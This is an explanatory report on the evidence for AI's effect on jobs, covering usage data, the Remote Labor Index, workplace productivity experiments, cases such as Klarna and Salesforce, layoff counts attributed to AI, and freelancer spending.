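Tomlinson and colleagues write that it would be a mistake to expect job losses wherever AI performs many of a job's activities, or higher wages wherever it mainly helps people with their goals, because the outcome depends on business decisions that are hard to predict. They give bank tellers and cash machines as an example.

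### Missing workers and interested parties

Usage logs can't show how many people have jobs. They record the requests people made, so they don't capture jobs that employers decided not to fill. They also don't show whether a person would otherwise have done the task.

To learn about staffing, Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. In *Working with AI* (2026), its economists write that these people reported few layoffs but less hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead matched Anthropic's categories to payroll records.

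Anthropic's survey of Claude users, which it linked to their conversations for the June report, has a similar gap. Of about 9,700 respondents, 10% thought it likely that they would lose their own job within a year, and over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects. These answers are expectations, and 30% of the respondents work in computing. The survey reached junior colleagues only if they also used Claude.

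Both companies also sell the product they are measuring. Microsoft employed all the researchers on the Copilot studies, and Anthropic uses Claude to classify Claude's own conversations. It isn't clear which way this would bias the figures, since a high augmentation share reassures workers and governments and a high autonomy rating impresses buyers. Anthropic publishes both. It also releases its data by task, so outsiders can sort the five patterns differently, as *The AI Skills Shift* did, but they can't read the conversations to check whether Claude chose the right pattern.

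### Work that AI can finish alone

Usage records only cover tasks that people think to ask AI to do. Researchers can instead give AI agents whole jobs and assess the results. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI did this with the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The work includes architecture, video animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each.

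An agent must complete each project by itself. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work, according to The Decoder. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* described performance as "near the floor". By July 2026, scores had risen to 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Part of the improvement came from better software around the models, which helps them plan and use tools. Developers have released stronger models since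 July, so the best rate is probably higher by now.

An automation rate of 15.8% would save a client less than 15.8% of the work, because someone has to check which projects succeeded. Suppose a client has 100 projects of 25 hours each, lets an agent attempt them all, and spends an hour inspecting each result. At a rate of 2.5%, the agent saves about 63 hours and the inspections take 100, so the client would do better without it. At 15.8%, it saves 395 hours, and the client's net saving is 295 hours, or 12% of the total. The freelancers lose all 395 hours, so the number of projects would have to grow by about 19% to keep them as busy as before.

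The labour saved could be smaller than the automation rate suggests if agents succeed mainly on short projects. It could also be larger, because the benchmark counts any work that falls short as a failure. A freelancer might finish an agent's nearly usable animation in five hours instead of spending 25 on the whole project, so the agent would have done part of the freelancer's work on a project it failed. The automation rate is therefore useful for testing claims that AI replaces workers, but it is a poor measure of how much labour AI saves.

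GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals 84.9% of the time on OpenAI's GDPval but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The gap is probably mostly due to the kinds of work tested, since a model that writes a good report may still be unable to deliver a finished 3D design or a video. Either score alone could mislead a finance director deciding whether to try the model or cut staff.

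Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests for Epoch AI, a research group. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful. But they argue that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole digital profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In an ordinary job, somebody first has to work out what the client wants, find the files and notice when the brief contradicts last month's. In the tests, most of that work is done before the AI starts.

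The effect on employment would still be uncertain even if an agent passed all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index. The index's list of projects is fixed, but clients who could get a video for a few dollars might order ten times as many, and might still pay freelancers for the ones that mattered most to them.

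## What experiments find when workers get an AI assistant

In the Remote Labor Index, an AI agent works without help from a person. In most workplace experiments, people keep their jobs, some of them get an AI assistant, and researchers compare how much each group gets done. These experiments are the best evidence for one part of an augmentation claim, that the tool helps its users. They can't test the other part, that it replaces nobody, because they measure output per worker and not the employer's staffing plans.

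### How much time an assistant saves

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 technical support staff at a large American software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered questions from small American businesses by text chat. In the autumn and winter of 2020–21, the company gave 1,636 of them an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The assistant followed each chat, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Staff could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

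The company did not choose at random who got the assistant. Everyone needed a three-hour training session first, and only two trainers gave them, so members of the same team started at different times. The researchers compared the change in each person's results with the change among colleagues who did not yet have the assistant. Managers had tended to pick people who were already better at the job, and the estimated gain is 24% if this is ignored. After adjusting for individual differences and experience, the researchers found that staff resolved 0.30 more issues an hour than the earlier average of 1.97, a gain of 15%. A small pilot in which the company assigned the assistant at random gave similar results.

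A 15% gain in output per hour reduces the labour needed per unit by about 13%. At 1.97 issues an hour, each issue takes 30.5 minutes of paid time, and at 2.27 it takes 26.4 minutes. If output per hour rises by a fraction x, hours per unit fall by x ÷ (1 + x). The difference between the two percentages is small here but grows with the gain. For example, doubling output per hour (a 100% gain) halves the hours per unit.

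If the number of issues stays the same, 87 people can now do the work of 100. The outsourcing company in the earlier example gets the assistant free and passes the whole saving on to its customers. For every 100 jobs it had before, it would have 91 if the demand elasticity is 0.5, 96 if it is 1 and 105 if it is 2, so employment would change by less than a tenth in each case.

Other assistants save much less. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 5,940 support staff at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, who had all been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

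Access to the assistant reduced the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, about five seconds. Staff used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats. The researchers estimate that using the suggestions in every chat would have shortened chats by 4.1%. Even that figure may overstate the labour saved, because staff usually had two or three chats open at once and spent no less time typing.

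The difference between the two companies probably comes from the work. The software company's chats lasted about 40 minutes, and staff spent much of that time working out what was wrong. Taobao's lasted under eight minutes and mostly concerned refunds, returns and deliveries, where company rules set what staff can offer. Time savings across a whole job can also be modest. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a Danish study of eleven occupations in which chatbot users reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours.

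Taobao customers' average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and the share who were dissatisfied fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%. However, customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the assistant makes service a little quicker and more pleasant, but not that it helps staff solve more problems.

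The experiment also covers only the software that assists Alibaba's staff. It leaves out the software most likely to have reduced their number, a chatbot that automates some of the work. Taobao's customers talk to the chatbot first and reach a person only if it fails to settle the matter.

### Why novices gain most

At the software company, the least skilled fifth of staff resolved 36% more issues an hour with the assistant, while the most skilled fifth saw no gain. Similarly, people in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while people with more than a year in the job saw no gain.

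The likely reason is that the assistant passed on what the best staff knew. Its makers trained it on the company's past chats and marked which ones came from top performers. The model could therefore pick up habits that nobody had written down, such as asking several questions before diagnosing a problem. Beginners who follow its suggestions get advice that colleagues took months to work out, while experts mostly get suggestions to do what they already do.

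Several of the researchers' other results fit this explanation. After the assistant was introduced, weaker and stronger staff wrote more alike, mainly because the weaker staff changed how they wrote. Chats about fairly rare problems became 14% shorter, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. Most beginners can already reset a password, but few have set up a court-ordered deduction from wages, so they have more to learn from the assistant about rare problems.

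Workers seem to have kept some of what they learned from the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how staff worked during occasional outages. Those who had used the assistant for three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The gain lasted among workers who had followed its suggestions closely, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough.

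The best workers may do worse with an assistant. At the software company, they resolved slightly fewer of their chats and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. Ni and colleagues found larger losses at Taobao, where they sorted staff into fifths by the customer ratings they had received before the experiment. The assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem.

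The researchers suggest that the assistant disrupted the routines of the top fifth of workers. These workers switched to other customers' chats for longer, answered more slowly later in a chat, and had more customers contact Taobao again within ten minutes. The researchers found little support for other explanations, such as harder cases or worse suggestions.

The estimated effects on ratings may be too large, though. The researchers ranked people using about 30 ratings each, so some of those at the bottom had been unlucky and would have improved the next month even without an assistant. The control group should correct for this, but the figures imply that it did not improve at all, which is hard to believe: ratings in the bottom fifth rose by 0.80 points among staff with the assistant, and the estimated effect is 0.81. The loss at the top raises the same doubt, since lucky people tend to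 slip back. The rise in repeat contacts is somewhat better evidence, because the researchers did not use it to rank anyone.

### More employable novices or fewer trainees

The gains for novices could affect jobs in two opposite ways. Beginners may become more employable, because a company can hire people without experience and have them working well within weeks. Or the company may need fewer people, including trainees, and have less reason to pay for experts.

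Without the assistant, new staff at the software company resolved about 1.8 issues an hour at first and 2.5 after eight to ten months. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 after two months and passed 3 after five. This helps recruits, but a company that needs to resolve 250 issues an hour could also replace 100 experienced workers with 83 who have used the assistant for five months.

An AI assistant could cut job openings by a larger percentage than it cuts staff. Fewer people left the software company once they had the assistant, especially among newer staff, and customers were politer to them, which made the job better. But contact centres lose about 60% of their staff each year by one industry estimate, so most of their hiring replaces people who leave. If the assistant lets a team of 100 shrink to 87 and cuts its turnover from 60% to 50%, the team's yearly hiring falls from 60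 people to about 44. Someone looking for a first job would then find about a quarter fewer vacancies, even though the assistant would make them more capable.

Trainers could lose work too. Supervisors in the industry spend at least 20 hours a week coaching weaker staff, and the assistant does some of that coaching during every chat. At the software company, customers also asked for a manager less often.

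The assistant learned from experts' chats, a benefit of employing them that a yearly budget might miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best staff increasingly followed its suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If experts contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions will have less to learn from when new problems appear. The researchers found no decline in the assistant during the study, which lasted only a few months.

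The researchers could not observe wages, overall demand for labour or the kind of people the company hired. They write that, in the longer run, companies might hire more novices or develop more powerful AI to replace them. The results support the claim that AI assists workers by improving productivity, learning and working conditions, but they are equally compatible with either outcome for jobs. The recent fall in hiring of young people in some occupations fits replacement better, though it may have other causes.

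### One person in place of two

Support staff mostly work alone, so an assistant that helps one of them affects colleagues only indirectly. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI assistant affects teamwork. They ran one-day online workshops in 2024 at Procter & Gamble, a household goods company. The company usually develops early product ideas in small teams of research and commercial staff, so they used pairs with one of each.

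*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment in which 791 employees were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own part of the business, and experts scored the quality of the proposals without knowing which group they came from. The table gives the results from the published version of the paper, compared with people working alone without AI. The second column is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, and 0.37 of a standard deviation is an improvement of about 10%.

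| Who wrote the proposal | Gain in quality | Chance of a proposal in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it, so the AI both helped its user and replaced the second person. A proposal of the same quality took one working day of staff time instead of two, a far larger saving than the 13% at the software company. An advertisement could accurately say that the tool made employees more creative or that it halved the staff needed for a proposal.

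AI improved the work of people on their own by 0.37 and that of pairs by about 0.15. The researchers treat the 0.15 as help that any user would get, and the rest, about 60% of the 0.37, as a replacement for what a colleague would have contributed. They call this split indicative because pairs and individuals used the AI differently. The gain for pairs was also too uncertain to rule out no gain.

Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an outstanding proposal, which the researchers present as a reason to keep teams. But two people working separately with AI would each have a 7.7% chance, so the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 15%, the same as for the pair. The estimates are rough, but they give a company little reason to prefer a pair to two people working apart. A stronger argument for human colleagues may be their judgement, since pairs without AI picked their own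 best idea about half the time, compared with 37% for people using AI.

The novice effect was weaker here. Among employees who rarely worked on new products, AI improved individual work by 0.32, while pairs without AI did hardly better than individuals. This fits the idea that AI supplies missing know-how, but employees who developed products for a living gained even more from AI, 0.43. Experts may benefit more from AI when coming up with ideas than in support work, because even they can use more suggestions.

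The experiment favours AI in one way, because the members of each pair mostly didn't know each other, and colleagues who have worked together for years might do better. Four of the researchers were employees of Procter & Gamble and another had worked for it as a consultant. The company also gave money to their institute at Harvard.

Whether the company needs fewer product developers depends on how many proposals it wants. With AI, 100 people who used to write 50 proposals a day in pairs could write 100 a day by working alone. The company might want the extra proposals, since most early ideas are dropped, or it might find that testing and manufacturing were already the bottleneck. The workshop lasted one day, and nobody's job depended on it.

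### When an assistant slows people down

Experiments with software developers have found both large productivity gains and a loss. In studies summarised in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), developers with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished a set task 56% faster than those without it. In a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, the average gain was 26%, which means 21% fewer hours per unit of output. Most of the gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

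In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced developers. They listed 246 tasks they already planned to do on open-source projects they had long worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026).

For these people and these tools, even the simplest augmentation claim was false. The developers already knew their projects well, so the assistant probably had little to teach them, as with the best support staff. Taken literally, a 19% increase in time means work for 100 developers would need 119. No company would hire 19 more people for that reason, since it could let its developers stop using the tool.

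The developers believed that AI had made them faster, and they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. This matters for jobs because employers often rely on what staff tell them. A manager who asked these developers how much time AI saved might have left posts empty because of a saving that did not exist. The hours-saved calculations that buyers use to justify software have the same weakness.

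### From assistants to agents

The support, Alibaba and Procter & Gamble experiments all tested assistants that suggest text while a person does the work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that earlier productivity studies, including those of programming, tested tools that complete code or hold a conversation. A developer who uses an agent hands over the whole task instead, so results for assistants may be a poor guide to the effects of agents.

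METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, in August 2025, when many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code. The ten developers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits 4% faster, but neither result is statistically distinguishable from no change. An outside analyst, TFD (2026), estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* a gain of 6% overall and 12% on tasks the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

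The true gain was probably larger, because the trial lacked the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR also paid $50 an hour in this trial, down from $150, which made it easier to decline.

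Agents also make working time harder to measure. Developers often did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If an agent runs for three hours but needs 20 minutes of a developer's attention, the labour involved is closer to 20 minutes. Timing single tasks may miss that difference, which could matter a lot to an employer deciding how many developers to keep. A fairer test would compare what whole teams produce over several months.

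A survey avoids some of these problems but depends on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, how much AI helped them. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to questions about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times.

The gap arises partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive chart in an hour instead of three days, for a project that hardly needed one. Without AI, nobody would have been paid to make the chart, so the time saved doesn't reduce paid work. The lower figures are therefore more relevant to employment. A gain of 1.4 to 2 times means 29% to 50% fewer hours for work of the same value, compared with 67% fewer if people were three times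 as productive.

One of the questions about value asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace that person. Someone who answers "two" is reporting both a personal gain and one colleague the team doesn't need to hire.

Even the lower figures are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who use AI most reported the largest gains. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew how much developers had misjudged the benefit in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

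Agents may also change who gains. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude succeed with it substantially more often than newcomers do. These users are experienced with the tool, not necessarily in their occupation, and newcomers who found it useless may have stopped using it. But the pattern could plausibly extend to occupational skill. An assistant suggests to a beginner what an expert would say next, and the customer's reply soon shows whether it worked. An agent returns finished work, and someone has to know enough to ask for the right thing and notice mistakes in the result. If skill does matter more with agents, the evidence that AI makes novices more employable may not apply to them, because it comes mostly from the kind of product that companies are now moving beyond.

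## What employers do with the labour saved

These experiments did not track what the employers did next. When staff need fewer hours for the same work, an employer can sell more, leave vacancies unfilled, dismiss people, move them to other work or shorten the working week. Most firms probably do several of these at once, and few publish how much of the saved time goes to each.

The software company's assistant cut the hours needed per issue by about 13%. In a team of 100 people working 40-hour weeks, that frees about 520 hours a week, equal to the hours of 13 people.

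| Choice | What happens in the team of 100 | What the employer needs | Where an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More output | The team handles 15% more cases | Customers for the extra cases | Sales figures |
| Fewer hires | Nobody replaces the next 13 people who leave | Time | Job advertisements |
| Layoffs | 13 people lose their jobs | Money for severance pay | Announcements and official notices, if the cut is large |
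| Other work | 13 people join another team | A team that needs them | Job titles in payroll records |
| Shorter hours | Everyone works 34.8 hours a week | Willingness to pay the same salaries for less time | Records of hours worked |

A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone by not replacing staff who leave, and it can shrink faster if its turnover is higher. A contact centre with 100 staff that loses 60% of them a year could cut 13 jobs this way in under three months, while an office of the same size that loses 15% a year would need more than ten months. A count of layoffs would miss all of these lost jobs.

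Saved labour is harder to trace when it moves to other work. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Andy Challenger describes a large company whose AI answers employees' questions about the staff handbook and their benefits, which gives its human resources staff more time to talk to people about their careers. Challenger is an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. In his example nobody lost a job and the company saved no money on pay, much like the contact centre that kept everyone and offered shorter queues.

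There is least evidence for employers using the saved labour to shorten hours. Cutting a salaried team's week from 40 hours to 34.8 doesn't reduce its cost, so the employer gains only if the shorter week helps it keep staff. The same change would cut hourly workers' pay by 13%.

### What executives expect to do

Economists at two Federal Reserve banks and Duke University surveyed 734 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The executives estimated how AI had changed their company in 2025 and would change it in 2026, choosing from bands such as "decreased somewhat (-1 to -5%)". The researchers converted each band to its midpoint and averaged the results.

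Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to raise output per worker by about 3% in 2026 and to lower employment by 0.7%. A 3% gain would have let them produce the same output with 2.9% fewer people, so they planned to use about a quarter of it to reduce their workforce. Smaller companies expected a similar gain in output per worker and almost no change in employment.

The remaining three quarters may not all become extra sales, because some of it may not exist. Executives reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but the gain in revenue per employee was only about 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue will arrive later. But the executives may be mistaken about the gain, as the developers in METR's first trial were about theirs.

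In *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues report that when the executives ranked their reasons for investing in AI from 0 to 4, improving labour productivity came out above cutting labour costs. This suggests that they are seeking more output. But both reasons can apply to the same purchase, and a finance chief may prefer to cite productivity even in an anonymous survey.

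The researchers also asked, in an open question, which roles AI would replace. Half of the executives wrote that it would replace none, 6% weren't sure, and 44% gave answers that implied some replacement. Executives in that last group reported small falls in employment at their companies because of AI, while those who expected no replacement reported small rises.

The executives' answers, weighted to represent the whole economy, imply 501,836 fewer jobs in 2026, with a margin of error from about 262,000 to 741,000. That is less than 0.4% of the workforce. Three quarters of the loss is in finance and highly skilled services. The survey took place before AI agents became more widespread during 2026, so the executives may have changed their plans since.

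### Klarna

Individual companies give more detail than a survey, though they choose what to disclose. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its new AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time support agents. It said the assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total, and that customers now resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11.

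Klarna's figure of 700 is calculated from workload and is not a count of people who left. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats take about 422,000 hours, or a month's work for about 2,600 people. The figure would be right if each agent handled nearly four chats at once, or if the assistant took the shorter ones. Support staff at Taobao usually had two or three chats open, so 700 looks cautious, if anything.

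Most of the agents worked for outsourcing companies that provided Klarna's customer support. Klarna could use fewer agents without laying off any of its own staff, and the outsourcing companies could move the agents it no longer needed to other clients or let them go. Any layoffs would show up in those companies' payrolls, where they would be hard to connect with Klarna.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later boasted that the company could "do much more with less", according to Axios. In May 2025, he told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. He said the company had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. The scheme, which began as a pilot, would let the new agents work remotely and choose their hours.

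Klarna's renewed hiring shows that it had cut human support further than its customers liked, not that AI had failed to replace anyone, as some commentators concluded. The pilot is unlikely to have brought back nearly as many agents as the software had displaced. Klarna was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to emphasise low costs in 2024 and good service in 2025. It kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it was telling investors that the software did the work of 853 agents.

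### Salesforce

In 2025, Salesforce's Marc Benioff said that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". Salesforce then said that its AI agents had reduced the number of cases, that it no longer needed to fill support vacancies, and that it had moved hundreds of people into sales, consulting and similar work.

The "hundreds" of staff moved to other work number fewer than 1,000, so they account for at most a quarter of the 4,000 posts cut. The other 3,000 or more people must have resigned, retired or lost their jobs. If 15% of support staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, a team of 9,000 takes more than three and a half years to shrink to 5,000. Salesforce launched Agentforce in late 2024, less than a year before Benioff spoke. Either people left unusually fast, or Salesforce dismissed some of them, or the decline started before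 the AI agents arrived.

Salesforce has reported that its AI agents resolve 70% of enquiries on its help site. If all the support work had passed through that site and every case had taken equally long, 2,700 people could have handled the rest, but Salesforce kept 5,000. The cases left to people may take nearly twice as long as the average case did before, or the help site may receive only part of the work. Both explanations are plausible, and both are reasons for a buyer not to base staffing plans directly on a resolution rate.

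Salesforce sells the software it credits with the reduction, so Benioff's remark also advertised it. Still, the company gave both the old and the new headcount, which Artisan has not done for any of its customers.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employers give. Its figures are the most widely quoted measure of AI layoffs. The table combines figures from *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), *AI job cuts near 21,000* (Human Resources Director, 2026) and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

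| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |

Announced job cuts fell by 41% from 2025 to 2026, while cuts attributed to AI rose by 160%. Much of the overall fall was unrelated to AI, because the federal government had cut its workforce heavily in 2025. Announced government cuts dropped by 92% to 23,794, which implies close to 300,000 the year before. Excluding government, announced cuts fell by a little under a quarter.

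AI's share of job cuts would have been about 11% if employers had made as many other cuts as in 2025. That is roughly double the 2025 share, whereas the actual share was four times as high. The number of AI-related cuts is therefore a better guide to the trend than the percentage.

The absolute number is also an imperfect measure. Challenger records the reasons employers state for cuts without checking them, and it counts planned cuts, some of which employers never make or spread over many years. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator, advises caution in its guide to the figures because they do not separate near-term cuts from later ones.

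In November, Procter & Gamble announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce, which makes and ships its goods, by 20% to 30% by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 job cuts that month, more than in any month since at least 2012. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's four-year plan probably accounts for much of the month's total, and perhaps for most of the cuts attributed to AI.

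Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, their highest monthly figure on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its reductions. Andy Challenger thinks the main change is that cuts have spread beyond technology companies. He may be right, but it is too early to tell from so few large announcements in a month.

Challenger's count also leaves out jobs that disappear without an announcement. Economists at Goldman Sachs keep a similar tally, which reached 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg points out that it misses hiring freezes, unadvertised vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave. Challenger's count for roughly the same period is about 193,000. The similar totals don't confirm the reasons employers give for layoffs, because both counts rely on those reasons.

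The executives in the survey expected AI to remove about 500,000 jobs in 2026, while employers had attributed only 142,393 planned cuts to it by the end of November. If the executives were roughly right, most of the reduction happened unannounced, through unfilled vacancies and dismissals too small to attract attention. The survey figure is also net of the jobs that some companies expected to add.

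### AI washing

AI washing means overstating the role of AI, in this context by blaming it for layoffs that have another cause. Chief executives have a motive to do this, because crediting AI makes them seem ahead of competitors and avoids admitting a problem such as falling sales or excessive hiring. Axios notes that investors also want proof that spending on AI is paying off.

The monthly figures for job cuts attributed to AI look suspicious because they fell by 97% between May and October, then rose more than sixteenfold in a month. Neither the abilities of AI nor its use in companies changed like that. According to Goldman, the share of American workplaces using AI was still rising and had reached 25%. The swings must come from a few large announcements and from what employers think is a good explanation at the time.

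Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that labour data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. That is evidence against the most dramatic claims, but 142,393 cuts are about a tenth of one per cent of American jobs, so they could all be real without showing up in national data. The magazine suggests a more useful test for a single layoff: if the plan doesn't specify the work that AI will change, it looks much like ordinary cost cutting.

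A company can truthfully say it cut jobs "because of AI" even if no software does the workers' jobs. Andy Challenger argued in April that AI was replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing the roles. For example, if a company dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres, their work is dropped or passed to colleagues. Another company may dismiss staff because it expects AI to do their work next year. If the software is worse than expected, the company may have to hire again, as Klarna did on a small scale.

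Employers can also understate the role of AI, as some may have done when they softened their language in 2026. A company might therefore blame AI for a layoff one year but not for a similar one the next, depending on whether it is more afraid of looking badly run or of looking eager to replace its staff.

### What employers told New York

Large employers in the United States have to warn the authorities before a mass layoff. In March 2025, New York's Department of Labor added a box to its notice form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those who tick it must name the technology.

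More than 160 companies filed notices over the following year or so, and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They gave reasons such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or a move. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the companies that filed, and all three have talked publicly about adopting AI.

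In 2025, employers nationwide attributed about 5% of announced job cuts to AI. At that rate, seven or eight of the 160 companies would have ticked the box. It is still surprising that none did, although the comparison is rough because a few large technology companies can account for a large share of cuts but only a small share of companies.

One explanation is that AI had little to do with these layoffs, and that companies exaggerate its role to investors. Another is that companies are more careful on an official form, which unions, lawyers and politicians can read. The National Law Review suggests that employers may not have understood the question. The state changed the form but not the law behind it, so employers may have wondered whether they had to answer. The form also doesn't define automation or make clear whether AI must be the only cause or one of several.

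An employer that cut staff to pay for AI, or in the hope that AI would do their work later, could honestly leave the box empty and still mention AI to investors. New York's count of zero is therefore weak evidence that AI eliminates no jobs, and somewhat better evidence that AI rarely takes over a whole team's work shortly before a mass layoff. The count doesn't cover vacancies that employers leave unfilled, since nobody files a notice about those. California's governor signed a more explicitly worded law in September 2026. It requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

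### Spending on freelancers

Freelancers are easier to cut than employees. A company that stops ordering translations doesn't have to give notice, pay severance or announce anything, so these losses appear in neither Challenger's figures nor New York's. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) looked for them in the records of Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for other businesses and employs Stevens as a director.

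The records cover thousands of companies from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Stevens compared their spending on seven online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, with their spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14%, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that used these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

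These totals can't show whether the same companies replaced freelancers with AI for the same work. Stevens grouped companies by the share of their spending that went to the marketplaces just before ChatGPT appeared. The most dependent group had spent at least 75% there, and the least dependent group no more than 25%. If AI replaces freelancers, the most dependent companies should have cut freelance spending more and increased AI spending more than the others.

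By the third quarter of 2025, freelance marketplaces' share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more among the companies most dependent on them than among the least dependent, and AI's share had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens divides one change by the other and estimates that the most dependent companies spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every $1 they stopped spending on freelancers. For the next group, which had spent between half and three quarters of its money on freelancers, the estimate is $0.30.

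The data probably support nothing more precise than "a few cents" for the first figure. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents, and the 20- to 25-fold saving that Stevens also mentions implies four or five. The calculation leaves out AI from Google and Microsoft, which Stevens couldn't identify reliably, and the pay of any engineers who set up the tools.

A more serious problem is how Stevens chose the groups. A company that spends 75% of its money on freelancers in one quarter is likely to be a small firm in the middle of a project. Three years later it would probably spend a smaller share on them even without ChatGPT, because the project would be over or the firm would have grown and rented an office. Some of the money might have gone to employees hired to do the freelancers' work. Stevens acknowledges that the most dependent companies had also spent unusually heavily on the marketplaces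 at the end of 2021, which makes the later drop harder to attribute to AI.

The totals also suggest that most AI spending had little to do with freelancers. Across all the companies, AI's share of spending rose by more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell. Much of the money probably went on tools for employees or on AI in the companies' own products. The study makes it plausible that companies replaced some contracted work with AI at a small fraction of the cost. It provides much weaker evidence of how many freelancers lost work as a result, and Stevens warns against drawing conclusions about total demand for labour.

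### Companies that adopt AI and grow

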